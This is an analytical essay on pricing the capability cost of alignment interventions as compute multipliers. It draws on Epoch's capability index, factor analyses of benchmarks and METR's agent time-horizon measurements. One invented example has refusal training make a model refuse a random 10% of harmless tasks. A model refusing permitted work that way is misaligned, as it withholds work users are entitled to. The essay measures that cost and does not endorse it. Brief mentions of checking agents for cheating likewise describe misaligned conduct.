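Under the geometric mean, one very large gain can hide widespread damage. Davidson and colleagues estimated a 3,900-fold gain for InstructGPT on one task. If, hypothetically, the same training raised the compute needed for each of nineteen other tasks by 50%, the geometric mean of the twenty multipliers would be 0.97, a small net gain. The arithmetic mean would be 1.43, because a multiplier cannot fall below zero and so the improved task can lower the mean by at most 0.05.

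The compensating rule offsets gains against losses in points, while the geometric mean offsets them in doublings of compute. If one task gains 3 points and an equally valuable one loses 3, the compensating rule gives a price of 1.00, however many points a doubling adds on each task. Suppose a doubling adds 6 points on the improved task and 1 on the damaged one. The separate costs are then minus half a doubling and plus three doublings, which average 1.25 doublings, so the geometric mean gives a price of about 2.4.

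Whether a gain should cancel a loss depends on who receives each. Leike observes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that customers who care about a capability have a reason to move to a competitor whose model is better at it. The first InstructGPT got worse at some translation tests, although OpenAI mostly fixed this by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the later training. A customer who only needed translations would have benefited little from gains on other tasks. In such cases the developer should count every multiplier below one as one. The pair of 2.0 and 0.5 then has a geometric mean of 1.41.

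### Losses that no compute repairs

If one task has no finite multiplier, neither the arithmetic nor the geometric mean is finite. The median can fail to reflect this. P's median would still be 1.05 even if P made agentic work impossible to restore.

One way around the problem is to cap the agentic multiplier, but the result then depends on the cap. A cap of 100 gives P a geometric mean of 4.8, and a cap of 10,000 gives 22. Dropping the agentic task is worse, because P's combined multiplier then falls to 1.05 just when its damage becomes permanent. Averaging compute efficiencies, with the lost task counted as zero, does give a finite answer. Efficiencies of 0.95, 0.95 and 0 imply a multiplier of 1.6, but using 1.6 times the compute would not recover the lost task, because no amount of compute can.

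The compensating rule is more useful here, provided that the customer will accept a gain on one task in exchange for a loss on another. Suppose two equally valued tasks each lose 3 points, and each doubling of compute adds 6 points on the first and nothing on the second. One doubling restores the total, but the second task stays 3 points down however much compute is added. A developer who publishes the resulting price of 2.0 should name the second task alongside it.

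### Averaging by share of use

If the extra compute is used when people run the model, it is natural to weight each task by its share of use. In one of Leike's examples, a model has to generate four answers on 10% of tasks and keep the best. He multiplied 4 by 10% and called it a 40% tax. A reader of *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a LessWrong post with extracts from the essay, corrected the calculation. The model uses four times the compute on 10% of tasks and the usual amount on the other 90%, so it uses 130% of the original compute in total, and the tax is 30%.

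The general formula is

extra cost = Σ s_i·(m_i − 1)

where s_i is a task's share of use and m_i its multiplier for compute per answer. One subtracts 1 because the developer would have paid for the first answer anyway.

In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Gooen (2026) uses this average to answer a common objection to expensive safety measures, that a laboratory which pays for them will lose business to one that does not. Gooen replies that the objection assumes the laboratory pays on every action. If it used safer agents costing 100 times as much for only the 0.1% of actions that could lead to catastrophe, its total bill would rise by roughly 10%. Gooen suggests confining the expense by learning to recognise the critical tasks, or by designing the work so that they pass through a narrow channel, as companies do when they let only a few trusted employees access the bank account.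 He concedes that the plan fails if risk is spread widely across tasks.

Leike makes a similar calculation for AI systems that do alignment research. If the compute for that research costs 1% as much as developing the next system, a 1,000% tax raises that figure to only 11%.

The arithmetic is sound, but the shares must be measured in compute, not tasks. Suppose the 10% of tasks that need four answers are long agentic jobs, each using 20 times as much compute as an ordinary request. They then account for 69% of the original compute, and the tax is 207% instead of 30%. Gooen's example is just as sensitive to this difference. If each critical action used 100 times as much compute as an ordinary one, total compute would be about ten times the original. The critical work Gooen gives as an example, developing and deploying frontier language models, is unlikely to consist of short requests.

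Leike thinks that even a true 10% performance tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch between models. He is less worried about the tax on systems used for alignment research, which don't have to compete for customers.

If we now read the multipliers for P and Q as compute per answer, the choice between them also depends on share of use. P uses less compute overall than Q as long as agentic work takes up less than about 26% of compute. P's overall multiplier is 1.15 when that share is 10% and 1.62 when it is 60%.

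This kind of averaging does not work for training compute. A developer can pay for extra answers on only some requests, but it cannot train a model twice as long for only a tenth of its users. Unless it trains a second model for agentic work, it pays for the whole run.

### Varied baskets give unstable rankings

If the combined figure covers only knowledge and coding, P costs less than Q under every weighting. Adding agentic work reveals P's main defect but makes the ranking depend on the weights. With the geometric mean, P costs less than Q only if agentic work has less than about a third of the weight.

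Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, found the same tension in benchmarks that rank AI models. They treat tasks as voters and models as candidates, and distinguish cardinal benchmarks, which average scores, from ordinal ones, which combine rankings. They define diversity as how much the rankings differ across tasks, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they are effectively random.

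To measure the stability of a cardinal benchmark, they replaced some of the correct answers in each task with random ones. This preserves the order of the models on that task but shrinks the gaps between them, so it affects the average in the same way as giving the task less weight. They then searched for the mixture of noise that changed the overall ranking most. Across seven cardinal benchmarks, plotted with three reference cases, the correlation between diversity and this worst-case change was 0.96 when they measured the change by counting reversed pairs of models, and 0.77 when they measured it by the largest move by a single model.

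OpenLLM, which includes science questions, mathematics and common-sense reasoning, had a diversity of 0.82, and the noise reversed 54% of all pairs. GLUE, a set of more similar language tests, had a diversity of 0.16, and the noise reversed 11%. In these extreme cases, nearly all of a task's answers could be random. When Zhang and Hardt kept at least half of the answers in every task, which is equivalent to varying the weights by at most a factor of two, they could still reverse 13% of the pairs on OpenLLM. Two reasonable people could easily disagree by a factor of two about how important agentic work is.

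Seven benchmarks are a small sample, and none of them ranks alignment interventions. Still, the mechanism is general: when tasks disagree, the weights decide.

Ranking the interventions on each task and averaging the ranks would avoid arguments over large multipliers, but the order of two interventions could then depend on which others are included. P ranks ahead of Q on two of the three tasks, so it has the better average rank, however bad it is at agentic work. Suppose the comparison also includes two interventions that are worse than Q on every task. Both have multipliers of 1.4 on knowledge and coding, and their multipliers on agentic work are 1.5 and 1.6. P then drops to fourth on agentic work, and its average rank becomes 2.0, which is worse than Q's 1.67, although neither P nor Q has changed.

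Adding a model to a comparison can reverse the order of two others. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, ranked fifteen models on a history exam by accuracy, speed and length of output. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all fifteen, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude 3 Opus. They found such reversals in 44 of 57 exam subjects. Majority voting between the measures avoids these reversals but can produce cycles, in which one model beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. They found cycles in 51 subjects.

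Arrow's theorem, a result in voting theory, implies that no method of combining rankings can avoid every such fault if the rankings can take any form. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting works when the rankings have enough structure. It is enough, for example, that the models can be placed on a line so that each measure rates one model best and rates the others lower the farther they are from it in either direction. This condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tried.

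Measuring task losses in compute avoids the problem with added candidates, as long as the untreated model stays the reference. P's geometric mean depends only on P's own multipliers and the weights given to the tasks, so testing more interventions cannot change it.

### The range that bounds every average

Whatever nonnegative weights a company chooses, the weighted mean lies between the smallest and largest multipliers. Replacing every multiplier with the largest one cannot lower the mean, and the new mean equals the largest multiplier, so the original mean cannot exceed it. The same argument works in reverse for the smallest. P's price therefore lies between 1.05 and 2.00 under any arithmetic or geometric mean, and Q's is always 1.30.

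If scores rise steadily with compute, the exact compensating price, meaning the compute multiplier that returns the total score to its old level, also lies between the smallest and largest task multipliers. At the smallest multiplier, no task scores above its old level, so the total can't either. The total must recover by the largest multiplier, because every task has then regained at least its old score. If one task can never recover, there is no upper limit, but the lower limit still holds.

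A company should therefore report the range next to the price, as 1.30 (1.05 to 2.00) for P and 1.30 (1.30 to 1.30) for Q. A reader who cares mainly about agentic work can then see that P might need up to twice the compute, which the equal averages don't show. If the ranges of two interventions do not overlap, their order is the same under any choice of weights. However, the range covers only the tasks that the company tested, and a single noisy measurement can set either end of it, so the company should first remeasure the tasks with the lowest and highest figures.

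## Using a single score of general capability

Changing the weights on knowledge, coding and agentic work can change how interventions P and Q rank. A developer who doesn't want to set weights by hand can run the treated and untreated models on many benchmarks, use a statistical fit to reduce each model's results to one number, and convert the difference into compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes such a number for leading models. The fit still gives some skills more weight than others, depending partly on how close models' scores on each benchmark are to the maximum.

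### Fitting one number per model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out to compare models that had not all taken the same tests. They assume that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b))

where score(m, b) is the score of model m on benchmark b, from 0 to 1, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score rises as capability passes that point, and it is steep when the questions are all about equally hard.

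The idea comes from item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Examiners apply the theory to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmark scores because question-level results are often unavailable.

Ho and colleagues use 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. Every model has results on at least four benchmarks. They choose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values. Shifting or stretching the whole scale would leave the predictions unchanged, so they set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65.

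The single number predicts most scores fairly well. It explains 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Some of the errors are systematic. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several do worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) keeps the same curve but has replaced least squares with a Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible values for each capability. Epoch publishes the average with a 90% interval and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model qualifies only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%. That rule could exclude the small models on which developers usually test an intervention, because these models may score near zero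 on most current benchmarks.

### From score to compute

The fit uses no information about training compute. To convert a fall in capability into compute, a developer needs to know how capability rises with compute when nothing else changes. Ho and colleagues estimate this within families of models that share a training recipe, using

C = k·ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the gain in capability for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, and b reflects the quality of the recipe. If an intervention lowers capability by Δ, it has done as much damage as dividing the training compute by

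e^(Δ/k)

Strictly, this is the cutback. It equals the compute multiplier if k is the same for treated and untreated models.

Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate k for three families, each with four models. They found a k of 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, averaging 0.168. The choice of family matters little for small falls in capability but a great deal for large ones.

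| Fall in capability | k = 0.12 | k = 0.168 | k = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.18 | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| 0.05 | 1.52 | 1.35 | 1.28 |
| 0.20 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

They could not explain why k was so low for LLaMA 3.1. Fitting one line through models from many families would give more data points but a worse estimate of k, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. The fit would count gains from better algorithms as gains from compute, so k would be too high and the price too low. A developer should therefore estimate k from its own untreated models at several scales.

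A small compute price corresponds to a very small change in the index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 ECI points apart and 0.68 to 0.84 apart on the original scale, depending on the version of Claude. One ECI point therefore corresponds to roughly 1.2 to 1.4 times the compute, and a price of 1.05 to about 0.2 points. A fall of 0.2 points would lower a score near 50% by about one percentage point on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and by about 0.4 percentage points on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks where scores change less per ECI point. A developer would need many benchmarks or many repeated runs to detect such small changes.

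### The weights that the fit chooses

When developers add a treated model to an existing index, they can hold the difficulties and slopes of the benchmarks fixed and estimate only the new model's capability. Leaving aside the small penalty, the least-squares estimate is the capability at which

Σ α_b·s_b·(1 − s_b)·(y_b − s_b) = 0

where y_b is the actual score on benchmark b and s_b is the predicted one. The last bracket is the miss, in points. The factor in front of it, α_b·s_b·(1 − s_b), is the steepness of the benchmark's curve at the model's level, and it determines how strongly a missed point pulls on the estimate.

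The value of s(1 − s) is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0196 at 98%. With equal slopes, a point lost on a benchmark at 98% moves the general capability score about a thirteenth as much as a point lost on a benchmark at 50%. This is because the 98% benchmark is close to its ceiling, not because anyone decided that the skill it measures matters less.

Write g_b for the steepness and l_b for the points that the intervention costs on benchmark b. For small losses, the fall in capability is approximately

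Δ = Σ g_b·l_b / Σ g_b²

If ten benchmarks all have the same steepness, a 20-point loss on one of them lowers the general score as much as a 2-point loss on all ten. A reader who sees only the general score can't tell a model that has become slightly worse at everything from one that has lost much of its ability to write code.

The formula is the compensating rule for pricing one purchase of compute, with a point on each benchmark valued at the steepness of that benchmark's curve. It gives a geometric mean of the task multipliers, weighted by g_b². A doubled compute cost on the benchmark at 98% therefore counts about 1/160 as much as a doubled cost on the benchmark at 50%, because steepness affects both how many points the doubling represents and how much each point counts.

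This can determine which has the lower price: P, which doubles the compute needed for agentic work and adds 5% elsewhere, or Q, which adds 30% everywhere. Suppose each task has one benchmark, the slopes are equal, and compute improves each score as the fitted curve implies. Q's price is then 1.30 whatever the scores are. P's price is about 1.09 if the agentic benchmark is at 90% and the other two are at 50%, but about 1.75 if the agentic benchmark is at 50% and the other two are at 90%.

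Epoch's current method reduces this effect. It assumes that scores vary less around their predicted values near 0% and 100%, so it treats a one-point miss at 98% as more informative than a one-point miss at 50%. For small misses the two effects roughly cancel, so a one-point miss has about the same influence at either level. The same calculation for P then gives 1.16 and 1.53 instead of 1.09 and 1.75. The method also estimates a noise level for each benchmark, and a benchmark with twice the noise of another has roughly a quarter of the influence.

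The older weights are still in use for narrower scores. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The first two take difficulties and slopes from the main index, the cybersecurity version takes them from a special joint fit, and all three re-estimate each model's capability by least squares. A developer who reported the mathematics and software scores alongside the general one would reveal some of the damage that averaging hides in the general score. Epoch scales every version to rise at the same overall pace, so these scores can show that a model is relatively weak at mathematics, but not that models have improved more slowly at mathematics than at coding.

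The choice of benchmarks also affects how much each capability counts. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing the questions. They also think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The main index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so removing a model's hacking skills would hardly change its score. The score would also understate the loss in medicine for the company that deleted hazardous biology, because none of the 38 benchmarks is a dedicated medical exam. Much of that loss would affect the general score only through the medical questions in MMLU, and with least squares those questions have little effect on the score of a model that already answers most of MMLU correctly.

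### How many abilities the scores reveal

A single score would be less of a simplification if AI models differed in only one way. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks of different kinds, such as coding and mathematics (0.68), as between benchmarks of the same kind (0.79). Epoch warns that these figures depend on the range of models compared. If the models range from GPT-2 to the latest Claude, almost any two benchmarks will rank them in the same order.

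Principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for most of the variation between models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies it to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, filling in each missing score from the five most similar models. The first component accounts for about half the variance. It looks like general capability because its weights are all positive and fairly even. Among the benchmarks that make up most of the total, the weights range from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

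A second component is much weaker, and only borderline significant against random data of the same shape. It gives positive weight to agentic benchmarks such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weight to video understanding (−0.35), visual physics (−0.28) and the hardest FrontierMath problems (−0.26). The five highest-scoring models on this component are all versions of Claude, so it is called "Claudiness". Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) later found the same tendency in domain-specific scores, although the gap in mathematics had shrunk to less than one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

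The second component is small, but it complicates pricing. It is independent of the first by construction, so a model can move along it without changing in general capability. An intervention that made a model worse at agentic work and better at vision and mathematics, in the right proportions, would have a price of 1.00 on the first component alone.

Epoch considers two reasons the first component might dominate. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take separate work to improve, but developers improve them all because customers want them all and developers can afford to. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic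 concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It regards developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence, though it grants that such training might still generalise well.

A 2026 extension of the index gives each model four ability scores instead of one, covering abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. Each benchmark weights the four differently, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The four-score version predicts held-out scores considerably better than the single-score version.

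It also needs more data than exist. Results cover only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and without added assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of abilities. The builders had to assume that human experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that each new release in a model family will probably improve on the one before. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently. The assumption about new releases is unsuitable for pricing an intervention, because if someone entered a treated model as the successor of the untreated one, the fit would raise its estimated abilities and hide part of the loss the developer wants to measure.

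### Differences between models and damage to one model

A general score may not capture an alignment intervention's effect on particular capabilities, even if benchmarks rise and fall together across existing models. Those models differ mainly because developers gave the later ones more compute, more data of every kind and better algorithms all at once, whereas an alignment intervention changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. Similarly, students who do well in physics also tend to do well in history, but a student who misses a year of history lessons falls behind mainly in history.

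Psychologists have argued for a century over whether correlated test scores show a single underlying ability. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates two meanings of general intelligence: a statistical summary of the fact that test scores correlate, and a single capacity that causes them to correlate. The correlation does not establish that such a capacity exists. Krakauer considers AI models an even weaker basis for the causal claim than people, because each model is engineered to improve on earlier ones. Early models score low across tests and later models score high, which raises the correlations whether or not a single capacity causes the improvement. Overlapping training data can also raise them.

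Krakauer also finds that the general factor changes over time. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers began to specialise in reasoning. The groups contain eight and four models, so the fall may be due to chance, but it would be expected if the correlations depended on what developers chose to improve.

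A much larger study gives better evidence on changes made after pretraining. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed answers by more than 4,000 models, many of them modified versions of the same few base models, on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. A general factor combined with a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers better than a general factor alone, scoring 0.95 against 0.90 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also found that post-training, the stage in which developers teach a finished base model to follow instructions or refuse requests, can raise scores on some benchmarks and lower them on others. These changes would offset each other in a general score.

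Data filtering tests the deep and contingent explanations more directly than correlations do. Rathi and Radford's filtering made models much worse on the medical text it targeted, while Shilov and colleagues' removal of biology text barely reduced general knowledge. If one ability governed everything, removing one subject should have made models worse across the board. Factual knowledge, at least, fits the contingent explanation. Reasoning might be different, because a model uses it in nearly every task.

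The best case for a general score is that some interventions cause broad damage, and a single score makes that damage easier to detect than any one benchmark does. If an intervention lowers the score by 2 points on each of ten benchmarks, and each measured difference has an independent random error of 2 points, no single result would be convincing. The average across the ten has a random error of only 0.6 points, so a 2-point loss would stand out. Hardy and colleagues offer some support for measuring broad changes this way. They found that the relationship between model size and the general factor was very stable across architectures, contributors and types of model, with a reliability of 0.97 out of 1, compared with 0.53 for raw benchmark scores.

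A general score therefore suits interventions that act like a smaller compute budget. A developer who spends 5% of a fixed training budget on text that teaches no other skill, or who adopts an architecture that is easier to inspect but learns more slowly, should expect somewhat worse performance on almost every task. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that architecture hardly changes how a model's losses on different datasets relate to each other, which is consistent with this. But filtering a subject out of the training data, making a finished model forget it, or training a model to refuse certain requests can damage specific skills, and a general score will understate the damage for anyone who depends on those skills.

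A developer who does not know which kind of damage to expect can compare the treated model's score on each benchmark with the score the fit predicts from its general capability. If the damage is broad, the differences should be no larger than they are for the untreated model. In the example of a 20-point loss on one of ten benchmarks, the fit would predict a 2-point loss on all ten, so nine scores would be 2 points better than predicted and one would be 18 points worse. Subtracting the untreated model's differences first removes peculiarities the two models share, such as a laboratory's usual strength in coding. If large differences remain, the developer should price the affected skills separately.

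### Whether capability has a scale

Another objection concerns the score's units. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) denies that any current measure of AI capability has equal steps of that kind. Nothing guarantees that one ECI point always represents the same increase in capability, whereas one degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale.

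The steps come from the assumed S-shaped curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic function places a score of 27% one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% level with it and 88% two units above it. A curve of another shape would space the same scores differently, and the data barely favor one shape over another. When Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the two versions explained almost the same share of the variation, 0.864 and 0.868.

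Lewis admits that this choice mostly affects fine detail and is more concerned about the benchmarks. Researchers design them to distinguish between current models, so the benchmarks change as the models do. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times those of older ones on average. Lewis suspects that the index appeared to speed up in 2024 partly because researchers introduced harder reasoning tests just as reasoning models arrived, though he calls the evidence far from conclusive.

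Converting capability to compute answers the objection about equal steps. Replacing capability with its exponential, or any other quantity that always rises with it, changes the scores of both the treated and untreated models. But the treated model still matches the same untreated model, whose training compute hasn't changed. The cutback therefore depends only on how the models rank in capability. Lewis accepts that effective compute supports statements about ratios, but adds that needing a tenth of the compute does not make a model ten times as capable. Measuring an intervention's effect in compute has the same limit, because it shows what a developer would have to spend, not how much worse the model is to use.

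The argument assumes that the developer has untreated models close in capability to the treated one. If the developer instead interpolates linearly between only four widely spaced models, as in the LLaMA families, the answer again depends on the spacing of the scale.

The conversion also doesn't fix the weights. Choosing another curve for the benchmarks changes the weights as well as the scale of the finished scores, because the factor s(1 − s) comes from the logistic function. With the cut-off straight line, a point counts the same at 90% as at 50%, given equal slopes. An intervention that damages skills unevenly could then rank differently among the models and receive a different compute price. The choice of curve would matter much less for an intervention that damages skills evenly.

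### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic has built its own version of the index, which it calls an "internal fork" to distinguish it from Epoch's public one, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third-party summary of that card, Anthropic fitted its version to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, which it combined with Epoch's public data. Few results connect the internal and public scores, so the two indices are not directly comparable.

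Anthropic used the index in that card to check whether progress was speeding up. It fit two straight lines to its models' scores over time, one before and one after a chosen model, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. According to *Overview*, from the same set of summaries, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3 depending on the model chosen, and Anthropic attributed the faster progress to human research rather than research by AI. Opus 4.7 then scored close to the earlier trend. A commenter under *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic as placing it about 1.0 point above a line that rises 13.6 points a year, which is less than a month's progress and within the margin of error.

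Lewis's objection applies fully to a ratio of slopes, because stretching the upper part of the scale would increase the later slope without changing the earlier one. Comparing a treated model with an untreated one to measure the capability lost would require less of the same index, and hundreds of benchmarks would help separate a small loss from noise. But outsiders cannot inspect most of those benchmarks, so they could not work out which skills determined the measured loss.

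## Weighting agentic skills

Intervention P doubles the compute a developer needs for agentic work, while Q adds 30%, so which one requires less compute overall depends on how heavily agentic work is weighted. Before debating that weight, the developer needs a reliable compute multiplier for agentic work, which is harder to get than one for questions with a single answer.

### How small errors compound

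Suppose a task has 100 steps, any failed step ruins it, and each step fails independently with a probability of 1%. The model completes the task with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. If an intervention raises the failure rate to 1.2%, success drops to 0.988^100, or 30%. The 50% horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time. With a failure rate of e per step, its length in steps is

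n = ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e)

It falls from 69 steps to 57, or by about 17%.

On a test of single steps, the same damage lowers accuracy from 99% to 98.8%, or one more wrong answer in every 500 questions. To detect the damage at two standard errors, a developer would need about 22,000 single-step questions per model, but only about 400 runs per model of the 100-step task.

Compounding alone does not raise the task multiplier, because the extra compute that brings the failure rate back to 1% also brings success on the long task back to 37%. The multipliers differ when the intervention damages an ability that the single-answer test does not measure, such as noticing and repairing mistakes. Suppose the model makes an error on 10% of steps and repairs 90% of its errors, so 1% of steps fail. If an intervention lowers the repair rate to 88%, the failure rate rises to 1.2% and the horizon again shrinks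 by 17%. A test that scores only first answers would show no change, so its multiplier would be 1.00.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, observes in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills and knowledge needed for single steps.

### How METR builds a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes, not by the number of steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

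1. Pay professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and take the geometric mean of their successful times. Where no reliable times exist, use estimates or times from quality checks.
2. Connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks.
3. Run the agent six times on each test task, and check for runs in which it cheated.
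4. Fit a curve of success against human time, and read off where it crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve has the form

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where S is the probability of success, t the human time, h the 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The suite has about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks, according to METR (2026).

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

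### Whether steps fail independently

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a simple model fitted METR's early results. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The model's curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one parameter instead of two. It implies that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon.

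METR's measurements are close to that ratio but inconclusive. Ord quotes 80% and 50% horizons of 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, and attributes the difference to noise. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites later METR figures of about 20 and 55 minutes for the same model, a ratio of 0.36. Across models, METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25.

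In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. Hamilton (2026) had fitted a Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

where λ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports, k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

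In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) shows that no curve of this kind can establish a falling failure rate. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the successes on long tasks come mostly from those that are easier per minute, and the average curve flattens even though the failure rate on each task is constant. When Zhao simulated such tasks, the fitted k was 0.53. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

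Zhao cites a finding that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. So much of the outcome depends on the task rather than on random slips along the way. Zhao then used pairs of runs to estimate k within tasks. No model clearly had a falling failure rate, and for five leading models in METR's older data the rate appeared to rise. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and Zhao accepts that a k above 1 may only mean that human time is a loose measure of difficulty.

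Experiments that track errors within a run test more directly whether errors are independent. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which researchers gave the model a plan and the necessary knowledge. Earlier errors made later ones more likely in models that answer without reasoning first, but when Qwen3 reasoned first, its accuracy stayed fairly stable up to turn 100. METR's staff also read transcripts of failed runs and saw that newer agents more often adapt to mistakes instead of repeating the failed action.

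The 17% figure is therefore a baseline that could be too high or too low. A small rise in the step failure rate lowers task success by more than compounding implies if one error makes others more likely, and by less if the agent repairs most of its errors. An intervention might also have no effect on most tasks but make the agent always fail a few that it used to always solve.

### When 50% and 80% horizons disagree

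An intervention can shorten the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. Suppose, using invented figures, that the untreated model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and β is 0.8. One company filters the training data, which makes the model weaker at tasks of every length and shortens all its horizons by 35%. Another trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also makes it refuse a random 10% of harmless tasks, regardless of length.

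| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 10 hours | 106 minutes |
| Filtering | 6.5 hours | 69 minutes |
| Refusal training | 7.6 hours | 45 minutes |

Refusal training does less damage when measured by the 50% horizon and more when measured by the 80% horizon. A customer who checks every result and reruns the failures might care more about the 50% column, while one who leaves the agent unattended should look at the 80% column or a higher threshold. METR's curve would blur this contrast because it always approaches 100% success on very short tasks, so it can't represent a model that refuses some of them.

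Even an 80% success rate may be far too low for unattended work, but the data don't support estimates at much higher rates. Ord notes that METR's curve and the Weibull fit the data about equally well, yet the Weibull gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

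### Where the measurements run out

In May 2026 METR added a notice that horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It had already increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). But in its progress report for February, METR called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated", and it says it needs still longer tasks (METR, 2026). A developer could not tell from this suite whether an intervention had cut a leading model's horizon from 40 hours to 30.

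METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. An intervention cannot lower a score that is already zero, so tasks like this cannot yet show whether it has weakened a model's judgment.

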